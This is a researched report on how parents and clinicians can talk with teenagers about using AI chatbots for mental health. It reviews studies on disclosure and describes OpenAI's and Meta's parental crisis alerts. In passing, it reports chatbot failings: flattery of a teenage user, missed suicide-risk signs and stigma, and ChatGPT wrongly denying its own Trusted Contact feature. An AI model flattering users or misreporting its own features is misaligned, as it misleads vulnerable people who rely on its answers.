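In the first example, the mother stops at her daughter's bedroom door. "I've been reading about kids who tell ChatGPT their problems," she says. "Please tell me you're not doing that." "I'm not," says her daughter. "Because it's not a therapist, and it keeps everything you type," her mother says. "Let me see your phone." "Mum, I use it for chemistry." Her mother looks at the phone anyway, finds chemistry questions, and goes back downstairs, and the daughter deletes the conversation about the quarrel.

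In the second, the mother brings it up over dinner. "There was a survey in the news," she says. "One in five people your age have asked a chatbot for advice when they felt bad. Do your friends do that?" "Some of them," says her daughter. "Priya asks it everything." "Like what?" "What to text people, mostly." Her daughter eats for a while. "I asked it about the thing with Ella." "What did it tell you?" "To wait till morning before I texted her." "That's better than what I'd have said. Was any of it wrong?" "It kept telling me how mature I was being, which was a bit much."

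In the first conversation, the mother makes clear which answer she wants, and her daughter gives it. In the second, the daughter can talk about Priya before she talks about herself. That conversation goes well partly because it is invented. A real daughter might shrug and change the subject, but her mother would have lost nothing and could try again another week.

How a parent reacts also matters. If the second mother had taken away the phone, her daughter would have learned that answering a friendly question can get her punished. Kollins tells parents not to blame a child for using something that is freely available. Desmond Patton, the University of Pennsylvania researcher, told Scary Mommy that parents should aim for "a balanced conversation, not a fear-based one".

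### Where the advice differs

Nearly all these clinicians want parents to ask without judging and to explain that chatbots make mistakes. The American Academy of Pediatrics and the Kids Mental Health Foundation both cite the American Psychological Association, so agreement among the three counts for less than three independent opinions would. Much of the advice is also what clinicians would suggest for any delicate subject, and showing that it works for this one would require separate evidence.

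They differ more over rules. Moore and colleagues recommend time limits, particularly late at night, when teenagers may be more emotionally vulnerable. Jason Nagata, a paediatrician at the University of California, San Francisco, also wants limits at night because, he told Chatterjee, some children chat until it disrupts their sleep. Wen does not mention time limits. The academy leaves the details to each family, and suggests adding chatbots to a Family Media Plan, its template for household rules about screens. None of them favours a complete ban, and the academy thinks telling families to avoid all chatbots is unrealistic and not very helpful.

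Limits at night can leave a teenager with nobody to ask. The girl with the quarrel asked ChatGPT at midnight because everybody else was asleep. Moore and colleagues partly deal with this by having families agree in advance on what to do instead, such as writing in a journal, doing breathing exercises, or contacting a friend, a parent or the 988 crisis line. A parent who sets such a rule could also say that it's fine to wake them up.

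Moore and colleagues also want parents and teenagers to agree that chatbots are off limits in a crisis. This makes sense because chatbots often miss indirect signs of suicide risk. But a teenager who breaks the agreement has one more thing to hide, so parents should probably add that they would still want to know if that happened.

#### Whether to look at the phone

Jennifer Katzenstein, a psychologist, favors closer supervision than the others. In Johns Hopkins All Children's Hospital's *Kids Turning to Chatbot Therapy* (2025), she says she regularly checks her own son's devices. She thinks parents should know which sites their children use, and even what they ask there, until the children are older and more independent. She adds that regular check-ins and the parent's relationship with the child matter more than monitoring software.

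The child's age probably explains much of the difference between Katzenstein's advice and that of clinicians who rely on questions. Reading a 10-year-old's chats is ordinary supervision, but a 17-year-old may feel as if someone had read her diary. Nearly half of the users in RAND's survey were 18 or older, and their parents have little choice but to ask.

Jacqueline Nesi, a psychologist at Brown University, suggests that children have their own chatbot accounts instead of using chatbots anonymously, because parental controls work only on an account. The academy recommends using the most protective privacy settings and reminding teenagers that they don't have to tell AI the truth or give it all their information. That is good advice for details like a surname or school, but lying about age can turn off a chatbot's protections for teenagers.

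#### Whether any mental health use is acceptable

Sheppard Pratt, a psychiatric hospital, takes the strictest position and tells people not to use AI when working on their mental health. It cites a Stanford study in which chatbots showed stigma towards conditions such as schizophrenia and missed signs that someone was considering suicide. These are strong reasons not to use ChatGPT as a therapist, but much weaker reasons not to ask it for a breathing exercise before an exam.

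Katzenstein would be "extraordinarily cautious" about any mental health advice from a computer. Wen accepts some uses, as long as chatbots do not replace people. Answering a question about patients under 15, the academy goes further and lists "a nonjudgmental space for sharing emotions" among the possible benefits for young adolescents. It also warns about relying too much on technology for comfort, and notes that Common Sense Media recommends against companion chatbots for anyone under 18.

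The American Psychological Association, which has addressed the subject several times, published an advisory on AI and adolescents on 3 June 2025, according to the UNC School of Education's *Espelage joins APA advisory panel on report calling for guardrails* (2025). In it, the association called the effects of AI on adolescents nuanced and put much of the responsibility on developers. *How AI Can Impact Adolescent Well-Being* (Gallagher, 2025) quotes the association's warning that adolescents may find it hard to tell a chatbot's "simulated empathy" from human understanding, and so may trust it too much.

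In its November 2025 advisory, the American Psychological Association accepted chatbots as a possible addition to "an ongoing therapeutic relationship", but not as a substitute for one. Taken literally, this approves of chatbots only for people who already have a therapist, which excludes most young people. But the advisory also acknowledges that a chatbot may be the only private outlet for some young people whose homes are unsafe or who have few adults they can trust.

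By June 2026 the association had published a guide for people who use chatbots anyway. According to epocrates' *APA issues guide on safer patient AI use in mental health* (2026), the guide tells them to verify what AI advises and to limit their use so that it doesn't crowd out sleep, work or time with others. These rules are more useful than a prohibition to a teenager who will ask ChatGPT regardless of what psychologists think.

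### Asking in the clinic

McBain and colleagues, quoted in Psychiatric News, write that the privacy of chatbots "poses risks" if young people do not tell health professionals or trusted adults about using them. Wen wants health professionals to ask about AI just as they ask about social media. Some healthcare organisations already do, according to TechTarget's *More kids use AI chatbots for mental health*.

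A 2026 paper in *JAMA Psychiatry* gave therapists similar advice. It called talking with patients about their AI use "essential", according to InsideHook's *Therapists Should Ask Patients About Their AI Use, New Paper Advises*. The paper also points out that professional guidance has focused more on how clinicians themselves should use AI than on talking with patients about their use.

Asking patients what they talk to a chatbot about can also bring out things they would not otherwise mention. They may find this easier to answer than "What aren't you telling me?" Tom Insel, a psychiatrist and former director of the National Institute of Mental Health, says in Michigan Public's *How are you using AI?* (2026) that people often tell chatbots what they cannot tell anyone else for fear of being judged. This can include suicidal thoughts, which a therapist needs to know about.

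Doctors can easily ask about chatbots in a routine appointment. Many American doctors interview teenagers using a checklist called HEEADSSS (home, education and employment, eating, activities, drugs, sexuality, suicide and depression, and safety). They usually cover at least the sensitive topics with the parent out of the room. The American Academy of Pediatrics recommends making AI a routine topic, like social media or sleep. Chatbots could come up under activities, along with social media, but sleep may be a better place for them. If a doctor asks the girl with the quarrel what she does when she can't sleep, she can mention ChatGPT without feeling that she is confessing.

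RAND's figures suggest that doctors who ask patients whether they use chatbots for mental health advice will hear "yes" fairly often, especially from those who have recently discussed their mental health with a physician. But doctors who ask only patients with known mental health problems will miss most users.

#### Do patients already bring it up?

The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* describes a survey of more than 1,200 licensed psychologists, more than three-quarters of whom said their patients discussed AI in therapy. Marie Bragg, a psychologist at NYU Langone Health, says in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI* that her patients of college age or younger frequently bring up AI themselves.

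This seems hard to square with RAND's finding that few users had told a trusted adult. But the psychologists were describing all their patients together, and one talkative patient is enough for a yes. Suppose a psychologist has 20 patients, each with only a 7% chance of mentioning AI. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.93²⁰ ≈ 0.77

or about 77%. So three-quarters of psychologists could hear about AI from their patients even if more than nine in ten patients never mentioned it. The same caution applies to the 15% of psychologists who reported that patients had developed delusional thinking associated with AI. That is a percentage of psychologists, and the percentage of patients must be far smaller.

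#### What to do with the answer

An article published by the Anxiety and Depression Association of America (ADAA) reported that many clinicians were curious about their patients' AI use but did not ask how much or in what pattern patients used it. Without those details, a doctor cannot tell harmless use from worrying use. The clinical guide *How to Counsel Patients About Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots* recommends finding out what the patient wants from the chatbot, whether they are using it safely, and whether it adds to professional care or replaces it.

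The girl who quarrelled with a friend would need about a minute to answer the questions. She asked a chatbot about it once and got sensible advice. Her doctor might remind her that chatbots tend to agree with people, then move on to other topics.

The American Psychological Association tells clinicians to look for patients with anxiety or obsessive-compulsive disorder who repeatedly seek reassurance from chatbots. For example, a boy with an anxiety disorder might ask ChatGPT 20 times a night whether he is going to fail a test. Each "you'll be fine" calms him for a few minutes, and he learns to ask again when the worry returns. A friend would lose patience, but the chatbot keeps answering. His therapist would treat the chatbot as part of the problem even if its answers were all kind and accurate.

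A third patient, afraid of meeting people, might use a chatbot to rehearse introducing herself. The association considers this reasonable, provided she goes on to practise with real people. It also advises therapists to agree on boundaries with patients and regularly review the chatbot's responses with them, in case any contradict the treatment.

*Tips for Clinicians to Help Manage Adolescent AI Chatbot Use* (Kelly, Logan and colleagues, 2026) advises clinicians to keep monitoring chatbot use and to work with the patient on a safety protocol and other ways of coping. It also recommends involving parents, which clinicians have to reconcile with whatever they have promised to keep confidential. Megan Kelly and Phoebe Moore, two of the psychologists who wrote the tips, also wrote the UMass Chan guide for parents.

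The American Psychological Association says that many clinicians are ill-equipped to advise patients about AI products. A doctor who has never used a companion chatbot could reasonably ask the patient to show her one.

### When talking is not enough

Clinicians broadly agree on the warning signs that call for professional help. Moore and colleagues list spending more and more time with chatbots, putting less effort into friends and family, becoming distressed when access is limited, and turning to a chatbot instead of people when upset. The American Psychological Association adds changes in sleep and mentions of an AI friend. It also recommends talking to anyone who suddenly starts repeating ideas or advice from a chatbot.

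Some of these signs are common in healthy teenagers. Many 14-year-olds become irritable when a parent takes away their phone, whether or not they use a chatbot. The imaginary girl at the start of Moore and colleagues' article matches their last sign when she turns to a chatbot at 2 a.m. to avoid waking her parents, but doing this once isn't a pattern. Nesi's advice to look at the whole child is therefore more useful than any single sign. She would worry about sudden and lasting changes in mood, and about a teenager who withdraws from friends, family or school. The Kids Mental Health Foundation suggests considering professional help if a child uses AI instead of eating, sleeping, doing homework or seeing friends.

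Nesi recommends calling the child's paediatrician first, though she expects most of these cases will need a mental health professional. Wen gives similar thresholds that do not depend on chatbots: symptoms that persist or interfere with daily life, and any thoughts of self-harm.

According to MindSite News' *Your Teen Is Probably Going to Turn to AI for Advice*, the American Psychological Association tells parents that professional support can be essential if a child is discussing self-harm, serious depression or suicide with a chatbot. A father who finds such a conversation on his son's laptop should talk to his son and get help that day, before discussing whether the boy should have been using ChatGPT.

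In the United States, parents and teenagers can call or text 988 at any hour, or text HELLO to 741741, to reach a trained person. If a teenager has already hurt themselves or seems about to, parents should stay with them and call 911 or go to an emergency department.

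## Does calm asking lead young people to tell more?

Parents who follow Todd Thatcher's advice to ask and listen assume that teenagers will answer, and that a calm reaction will make them more willing to talk next time. Psychologists have studied both assumptions for more than 25 years, though they asked about friends, free time and petty crime, not chatbots. The evidence for reacting calmly is somewhat stronger than the evidence for asking.

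### Where parents' knowledge comes from

By the late 1990s, many studies had found that teenagers got into less trouble when their parents monitored them closely. Stattin and Kerr (2000), in *Parental Monitoring*, pointed out that these studies had typically measured what parents knew but not how they knew it. A father may know where his son spent Friday evening because he questioned him, or because the boy told him without being asked.

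Stattin and Kerr surveyed 703 14-year-olds in central Sweden and their parents. They measured what parents knew separately from how parents might have learned it. Some questions covered what teenagers volunteered, such as whether they wanted to tell their parents about an evening out when they got home. Others covered how often parents started conversations about free time or school, and whether teenagers needed permission to stay out late on a weekday.

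Parents' knowledge came mainly from what their children chose to tell them. This was true for both boys and girls, whether the researchers used the parents' answers or the children's. Stattin and Kerr concluded that "tracking and surveillance" was not the best advice for parents, and that researchers should find out what makes children willing to talk.

"Surveillance" in this study meant asking questions and setting rules, not reading a teenager's phone, so the finding does not support Thatcher as clearly as it seems to. Asking, which clinicians now recommend, was one of the methods that seemed to contribute less. The Swedish results show that parents of talkative children know more, but not how parents could get a quiet child to talk.

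Later studies reported more favorable results for parents' own efforts. *Do Parenting Practices and Child Disclosure Predict Parental Knowledge?* (Liu, Chen and Brown, 2019) combined 32 studies of 10- to 18-year-olds. The table shows how strongly four things correlated with parents' knowledge, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one.

| | Surveys at a single time | Studies that followed families |
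|---|---|---|
| Child tells parents things unasked | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| Parents are warm | 0.47 | 0.44 (one study) |
| Parents set and enforce rules | 0.40 | 0.31 |
| Parents ask questions | 0.39 | 0.20 |

Parents who asked more and set more rules knew more, but the correlation for asking was half as large in studies that followed families over time. A correlation of 0.20 means asking accounts for only about 4% of the differences between families in what parents know. Parents who used guilt, shame or coldness to control their children knew less (a correlation of −0.21 across all the studies).

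That probably understates the role of asking a little. Parents who asked more also had children who told them more (0.44), and a teenager filling in a questionnaire may not remember whether she brought something up herself or her mother asked. In Liu and colleagues' statistical model, warmth and rules together explained almost half of the differences in how much children told. If that reflects cause and effect, parents have a good deal of influence over whether their children volunteer things.

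Aks, Schwarz‐Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Is parental monitoring just a way to acquire knowledge?*, accept that most of what parents know comes from their children, but they object to judging monitoring only by the knowledge it brings. They found only three studies that had tested how far parents' knowledge explains the link between monitoring and outcomes such as drug use. In these, it explained between 6% and 34% of the link. A teenager who knows her parents can see her phone's location may avoid some places even if they never look. Similarly, a girl who expects her mother to ask about chatbots now and then might treat ChatGPT's advice more sceptically, even if she never tells her mother about it.

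### Whether asking gets answers

Within a single conversation, children tend to tell more when asked. For *Do ask, do tell?*, Mounts and Valentiner filmed 68 American mothers and their children, aged about 12, discussing invented situations involving friends. The children disclosed something after a question more often than chance would predict. Thatcher similarly suggests asking what a teenager's friends are doing. But the children in the study were discussing hypothetical problems, so they had little reason to hold back.

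Villalobos Solís, Smetana and Comer (2015) had 102 teenagers keep daily diaries for *Associations among solicitation, relationship quality, and adolescents' disclosure and secrecy*. When mothers asked more, their children told them more but also kept more secrets.

When asked a question, a teenager may answer in part but deliberately leave out something she simply hadn't mentioned before.

Kapetanovic, Boele and Skoog (2019), in *Parent-Adolescent Communication and Adolescent Delinquency*, surveyed 1,515 Swedish students in three successive years, starting at about age 13. Parents who asked more tended to have children who told them more, with a correlation of 0.73. On its own, this does little to show that asking leads children to tell more, because close families would probably do both.

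The researchers therefore compared each family with its own average, to see whether children told their parents more than usual the year after their parents asked more than usual. This comparison removes the influence of anything that stays the same in a family, such as an easygoing mother or a chatty son, but not the influence of changes, such as a father who starts working from home and has more time to talk.

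When parents' asking rose by one standard deviation, the amount their child told them rose by about 0.17 standard deviations the following year, which is a small effect. Parents also asked more after a year in which their child had told them more. Stricter rules did not affect how much children told their parents.

The largest recent multi-country study was less encouraging. In *A Longitudinal Study of Parental Solicitation, Rule-Setting, and Psychological Control*, Selçuk, Buchanan and colleagues (2026) followed 1,215 teenagers in eight countries, including the United States, Italy, Kenya and Thailand, from age 13 to 16. How much parents asked did not predict how open their children were later. But two of the five survey questions about openness were about keeping secrets. When the researchers left those out, asking did predict slightly more telling (0.11 from age 13 to 15, and 0.09 from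 15 to 16).

This fits the diaries. Asking seems to get teenagers to tell their parents somewhat more, but not to hide less, so a teenager who responds to a calm question by talking about chemistry homework may still be keeping other things back.

#### The same question from different parents

The effect of a parent's questions may depend on how the parent usually treats the child. Baudat, Van Petegem and colleagues (2019) surveyed 351 Swiss students with an average age of 15 for *Parental Solicitation and Adolescents' Information Management*. They distinguished controlling parents, who rely on threats, guilt and pressure, from parents who respect their child's independence by offering choices, explaining their demands and listening to disagreement. Students whose parents asked more questions tended to lie more if the parents were controlling, but less if the parents respected their independence.

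"What did you do last night?" may sound like the start of an interrogation when a controlling father asks it, but like interest when the parent is one who listens. But Baudat and colleagues surveyed the students only once, so the lying may have come first. Parents who keep catching their son in lies may well question him more and threaten to punish him.

*The Swedish longitudinal Gothenland Millennium Cohort for studying wellbeing* (2025) reports a similar pattern, in which parents' questions can make outcomes worse when the relationship is poor. If so, conversation openers, however well worded, may be least useful to the parents who most need to find out what their child asks a chatbot.

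### After a teenager has told

How parents react when their child tells them something may affect whether the child confides in them again. *Open up or close down* (Tilton-Weaver, Kerr and colleagues, 2010) tested this by surveying 982 young people in three rounds. When parents reacted negatively to something their child had told them, the child came to feel more controlled and less close to them. Young people who felt this way became more secretive and told their parents less. Positive reactions predicted feeling closer to parents, which predicted telling them more.

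This can turn into a loop. A teenager whose mother takes away her phone for mentioning a chatbot may say nothing next time, and her mother, hearing nothing, may stop asking. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that parents asked less after a year in which their child had told them less, which suggests that this last step is common.

Following people over time helps establish the order of events but cannot rule out other explanations. A teenager who is already pulling away from his parents may be rude to them, which would provoke worse reactions and also predict more secrecy later. Tilton-Weaver and colleagues also found that the pattern varied with young people's psychopathic traits, so parents' reactions may not matter equally to every child.

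The long-term effect may also be very small. Selçuk and colleagues found a similar chain, in which teenagers whose parents used guilt or coldness when they were 13 felt more overcontrolled at 15 and told their parents less at 16. The chain was statistically significant, but a one-standard-deviation increase in guilt and coldness predicted openness only 0.01 standard deviations lower three years later. One bad reaction is therefore unlikely to stop a teenager from confiding permanently, which should reassure parents who have already reacted badly.

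Staying calm may also mean not looking too worried. *Facilitators and Barriers of Adolescent Self‐Disclosure Across Different Confidants* (2026) reviews earlier research in which adolescents disliked it when parents responded with sadness or worry, and welcomed emotional and practical support. It also describes a study that observed families discussing a conflict for ten minutes, in which teenagers talked about their feelings sooner when their parents showed that they took those feelings seriously. Main, Lougheed and colleagues (2018) write that adolescents who expect criticism are less likely to disclose.

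If a girl keeps quiet because she doesn't want to burden her mother, her mother's fear could discourage her from talking as much as anger would. That is hard on parents, since fear is a natural reaction to hearing that a child has told a chatbot she feels hopeless.

Leaving a quiet teenager alone also has risks. *Do Parents Meet Adolescents’ Monitoring Standards?* reports on 519 adolescents aged 12 to 17 who compared their own parents with a "good parent". Between 5.5% and 25.8% thought their parents should monitor them more closely, depending on the subject, such as phone use, health or money. These adolescents told their parents less and took more risks than those who were content with their parents' monitoring. Some teenagers who say little may be waiting for a parent to show interest.

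### What a doctor can promise

A doctor can offer to keep a teenager's secrets from her parents, which may affect whether she gets care. In *Confidentiality in health care* (1993), a survey of 1,295 high school students, 58% had health concerns they wanted to keep from their parents, and 25% said they would go without care in some situations if their parents might find out. Even more (69%) had concerns they wanted to keep from friends and classmates.

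Ford and colleagues (1997), in *Influence of Physician Confidentiality Assurances*, played 562 students at three Californian high schools a recording of a visit to the doctor. Each student heard one of three versions, chosen at random. The doctor promised complete confidentiality in the first, promised confidentiality with exceptions in the second, and did not mention confidentiality in the third. The students then answered an anonymous questionnaire about what they would tell this doctor and whether they would come back.

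Of the students promised confidentiality, either complete or with exceptions, 46.5% were willing to disclose sensitive information about sex, drugs or mental health, compared with 39% of those who heard no promise. They were also more willing to seek care in future (67% compared with 53%). Of those promised complete confidentiality, 72% were willing to return, compared with 62% of those promised confidentiality with exceptions.

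Because the researchers assigned the recordings at random, warmer families or more talkative teenagers cannot easily explain these differences. The 14-point rise in willingness to seek care is fairly well supported, but the rise in willingness to disclose is less certain. The paper reports a p-value of 0.02 for it, but a simple comparison of the two percentages has a margin of error of about 9 points, which is larger than the difference. More than half of the students would still have kept sensitive matters to themselves after hearing a promise. The trial also measured what students said they would do with an imaginary doctor, and some might act differently with a real one.

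Parents cannot make the same promise, since they are often the people a teenager wants the doctor not to tell. A mother can still promise, for example, that her daughter won't lose her phone for answering a question, or that she won't tell the girl's brother or grandparents what was said. Like a doctor, she would need an exception for danger to life. The trial suggests that stating an exception discourages some teenagers, but a mother who promised complete secrecy and then had to call a crisis line would probably lose more trust.

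A teenager who won't talk to her parents may still talk to a doctor who has explained what stays private. Doctors who want honest answers about chatbot use should explain confidentiality before they ask.

### Asking about suicidal thoughts

Some parents avoid asking about suicide because they fear putting the idea into their child's head. *Evaluating Iatrogenic Risk of Youth Suicide Screening Programs* (Gould, Marrocco and colleagues, 2005) tested this fear with 2,342 students at six high schools in New York State. The students completed two surveys two days apart. A randomly chosen half were asked about suicide in both surveys, and the rest only in the second.

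Students who answered the questions in both surveys were no more distressed than the others and no more likely to report suicidal thoughts. Among students who were depressed or had attempted suicide before, those who had already answered the questions seemed, if anything, less distressed.

The trial used written questionnaires and followed students for only two days, so it cannot show how teenagers react when a parent asks face to face. It also doesn't show that they answer truthfully, so a parent who hears "no" should keep watching for other signs. But it removes the main reason for not asking. If a father learns that his son has been telling ChatGPT that everything is pointless, he can ask the boy directly whether he has thought about killing himself.

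### From free time to chatbots

The family studies mostly covered where teenagers went, what they did and whom they were with. Parents have other ways to learn about these things, such as noticing that a daughter came home late or hearing about a party from another parent. A chatbot conversation in a bedroom at midnight gives parents much less to notice, so they depend even more on what their child tells them. Anything that encourages teenagers to tell them should therefore matter more.

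The effects of calm asking in the family studies are already small, and they could be smaller still for chatbot use. What a teenager types to a chatbot when she is unhappy is usually more private than where she went on Saturday. She might answer calm questions about Saturday in full but only shrug when asked just as calmly about the chatbot.

Averages also hide differences between families. *The direction of effects between parenting and adolescent affective well-being* analysed more than 14,000 daily diaries from 159 adolescents, and found that families differed in whether parenting affected mood or mood affected parenting. The link between a parent's asking and a teenager's telling may also vary by family. A parent who tries open questions for a month without hearing more has learned something about their own child that they could not have learned from an average.

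No trial of how parents talk to their children about AI seems to have appeared by early December 2026. *Feasibility and acceptability of the MentiParent AI chatbot* (2026) comes closest. Participants played a parent trying to reconnect with 14-year-old Danny after a long estrangement. An AI model played both Danny and a therapist who gave feedback. The study tested whether people could use the program and liked it, but did not test whether real children told their parents more.

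#### A trial that would settle it

Researchers could recruit parents of 13- to 17-year-olds and randomly split them into two groups for an hour of training. One group would practise asking open questions and reacting calmly. The other would learn about the risks of chatbots, so that both groups gave the subject equal attention. Before the training, the teenagers would tell the researchers in confidence whether they had asked a chatbot for mental health advice and, if so, whether they had told a parent. Six months later, the researchers would count how many of the teenagers who hadn't told a parent had since done so.

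The trial would have to be large, because the researchers could not recruit only families whose teenagers secretly ask chatbots for mental health advice. A letter inviting those parents would give the secret away. The researchers would have to enrol families of all kinds, and most of the teenagers would never have asked a chatbot for this sort of help.

Suppose that 10% of the silent users would have told a parent within six months anyway, and that practice in calm asking doubled this to 20%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

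(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 − 0.1)² ≈ 196

silent users. RAND's figures imply that roughly 16% of teenagers under 18 have asked a chatbot for advice, and most of these have not told a parent. If 13% of teenagers are silent users, each group would need about 1,500 families, or 3,000 in all, before allowing for any that dropped out.

The researchers would need to ask teenagers about lies and deliberate omissions as well as counting disclosures, because the diary study suggests that parents who ask more may also prompt more secrets. They would also want to know whether teenagers in distress got help sooner. That would take more families or a longer trial, because few teenagers become seriously unwell in any six months. The researchers would also have to warn teenagers that they would call a parent if someone's life was in danger, which might make some teenagers less honest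 with the researchers too.

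## Automatic alerts to parents

Some chatbot companies now message parents when a teenager's chat suggests serious distress, so a parent may learn of a crisis even if the teenager does not answer their questions. OpenAI launched its alerts on 29 September 2025, about a month after the Raines sued it, and Meta followed in July 2026. The alerts are for emergencies, so asking ChatGPT about a quarrel with a friend should not set one off.

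### How OpenAI's alerts work

A parent and a teenager must link their ChatGPT accounts before the parent can get alerts. According to OpenAI's help page *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, either can send the invitation, and the other has to accept it. A parent can link to several children, but each child can link to only one parent, so only one parent will get the alerts, even if the parents are divorced.

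Suppose the girl who quarrelled with her friend has linked her account to her mother's, and she tells ChatGPT that she wants to die. OpenAI's automated systems should flag the message and pass it to a small team of trained reviewers. If the reviewers see signs of acute distress, OpenAI alerts her mother by email, text message or phone notification, with links to helplines and advice. OpenAI aims to do this within an hour, according to Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), which rated ChatGPT an unacceptable risk.

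Common Sense Media's testers received alerts that included the child's name and a warning that a recent prompt might be related to suicide or self-harm, but not when the child wrote it. A mother who received one could not read the conversation, so she would not know whether her daughter was in danger at that moment or had been the day before, or whether her daughter had described a passing thought or a plan.

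OpenAI also notifies parents if it bans a teenager's account over conversations about violence. It announced alerts about eating disorders on 18 August in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), but Common Sense Media reports that these did not start until 10 September. When OpenAI launched the first alerts, it said in *Introducing parental controls* (2025) that it was working out when to call emergency services if a life was in danger and it could not reach a parent.

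Parents with linked accounts can also change some settings, such as turning off voice conversations or blocking ChatGPT during "quiet hours". Common Sense Media's testers got around quiet hours by changing the device's time zone.

Either the parent or the teenager can unlink their accounts at any time, and OpenAI tells the parent if the teenager does. The link also ends when OpenAI identifies the user as 18 or older. Nearly half of the users in RAND's survey were at least 18, so parental alerts would not cover them.

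### Trusted Contact, for adults only

Since 7 May 2026, an adult who uses ChatGPT has been able to name one other adult for OpenAI to notify if the user seems to be at risk of suicide. Users must be at least 18, or 19 in South Korea. The person they name has a week to accept, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026). The process then resembles the one for parents, with automated detection, human review and a short message that leaves out what the user wrote.

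ChatGPT first warns adult users that OpenAI may notify their contact, and suggests how they could start the conversation themselves. OpenAI's help page describes no such warning for teenagers. The warning gives users the chance to tell someone before OpenAI does, which most clinicians would prefer.

Few users may know that the feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), reporter Rhitu Chatterjee asked her editor and several other users, and none had seen a notice about it. Her colleague Megan Lim then opened a new account, and ChatGPT did not mention the feature during set-up. When Lim asked about it, ChatGPT suggested she might be thinking of another app. It corrected itself only after Chatterjee insisted.

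Lim seems to have been talking to ChatGPT aloud, which may explain part of the confusion, because OpenAI told NPR that Trusted Contact does not yet work in voice conversations. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside found the feature quite simple to set up but thought it might be harder for someone who was very upset. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, would like OpenAI to offer the feature to all users before they are in an emergency.

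OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but gave no numbers. Jennifer Lockman, a psychologist who runs a suicide prevention clinic at the University of Alabama, doubts that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts will sign up, because they often believe they are a burden. People in Whiteside's peer support groups liked the idea of choosing a contact in advance, while they were thinking clearly, but they had already told others about their suicidal thoughts.

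### What other companies do

According to Meta's *Alerting Parents if Teens Show Signs of Distress*, the company alerts parents who use Instagram's supervision tools if their teenager discusses suicide or self-harm with Meta AI, its general-purpose chatbot. It was also building ways to alert first responders if someone seemed to be at imminent risk. Separately, Meta announced in January 2026 that it would stop teenagers from using its AI characters until a new version was ready.

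Since 2025, Google has let children under 13 use Gemini if a parent manages their account through Family Link, its parental control service. The parent can turn Gemini off and is notified when the child first uses it, but the notification does not include what the child uses it for.

Fortune (2025) reported that Character.AI would end open-ended chats, its main feature, for users under 18 by 25 November 2025 and introduce age checks. In a lawsuit, the Kentucky Attorney General alleges that minors could still use the site's Stories feature to set up romantic and explicit scenes between characters.

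Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had faced several lawsuits from families who said their teenage children had killed or harmed themselves after using it, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). The site was still running, but the company said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it would wind the site down if no suitable buyer came forward. A court approved the rules for bidding on 4 November, according to *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

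| Company | Rule for under-18s | What it tells parents |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT from age 13, in a teenage mode | Possible self-harm or eating disorder, or a ban over violence, if accounts are linked |
| Meta | AI characters suspended for teenagers in early 2026; Meta AI still available | Talk of suicide or self-harm with Meta AI, if the parent uses Instagram supervision |
| Google | Gemini for under-13s only on accounts a parent manages | A child under 13 has started using Gemini |
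| Character.AI | No open-ended chat | Little reason for crisis alerts if the ban works |

### Do the alerts arrive?

Common Sense Media tested OpenAI's alerts in two ways. In the first test, it opened more than a dozen free accounts, registered them to teenagers, and linked each to a parent account. Testers then posed as four girls in crisis. One was suicidal, one was cutting herself, and two had eating disorders. The conversations lasted from under five minutes to an hour, and the girls were explicit about their problems from the first few messages. The parent accounts received no alerts.

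The second test used accounts on which testers had been trying mental health prompts for weeks. Before the teenage mode launched, they sent 990 prompts from one account. Psychiatrists had judged in advance that 541 of these called for crisis resources. The parent account received two alerts, one three hours after the first crisis-level message and the other three days after it. After the launch, testers sent 450 prompts from another account, including 251 that called for crisis resources. These also produced two alerts, but both came within an hour of testing on the subject.

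Two alerts for 251 prompts is not a success rate of under 1%, although Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026) makes it sound as if OpenAI missed nearly every crisis. The prompts came from a single account, and a parent who has just learned that a child may be suicidal does not need another alert for every further prompt. OpenAI also alerts parents to acute distress, and a teenager can need the number of a crisis line without being in acute distress.

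The first test is more worrying, but it also has problems. While reviewing a draft, OpenAI told Common Sense Media that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. Some of the test accounts had been linked for less time. Any eating disorder conversations before 10 September could not have produced an alert either. However, other accounts had been linked for more than three hours, and Common Sense Media stands by its interpretation.

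It concludes that alerts depend more on an account's history than on how serious a message is. If that is right, a teenager who has used ChatGPT only for homework would get little protection the first time she mentioned suicide. But the accounts in the two tests also differed in other ways. Those in the first were free, while the ones that produced alerts seem to have been paid. OpenAI's reviewers may also have recognised some of the conversations as tests. Parents who had linked their accounts that evening would not have known about the three-hour wait, because OpenAI mentioned it on its help pages only after the review.

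Better numbers would have to come from OpenAI. On the day of the launch, Torney and Radesky asked in *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens*, among other things, how many families have linked accounts, how long alerts take and how often the system misses a crisis. Common Sense Media's October assessment found that OpenAI had published no safety data on individual features that would let outsiders check its claims. OpenAI released its first report on teenage use at around the same time, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

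#### False alarms

OpenAI accepts that it will sometimes alert parents when there is no real danger, and argues that this is better than staying silent. Serious crises are rare, so even a good detection system produces many false alarms. OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. At that rate, 1,500 of every million teenagers with accounts linked to a parent's would show such signs each week.

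Suppose the automated system flags 90% of these teenagers and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag

0.9 × 1,500 = 1,350 teenagers in crisis

0.01 × 998,500 = 9,985 teenagers who are not

so about seven in eight of those flagged would be false alarms. The 90% and 1% are invented, but they show why OpenAI has people check before it contacts a parent. They also show why reviewers can't simply pass everything on. A father who gets three alarms about his son's essay on *Romeo and Juliet* will probably ignore the fourth. But the stricter the reviewers are, the more real crises they will miss.

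### Teenagers the alerts don't reach

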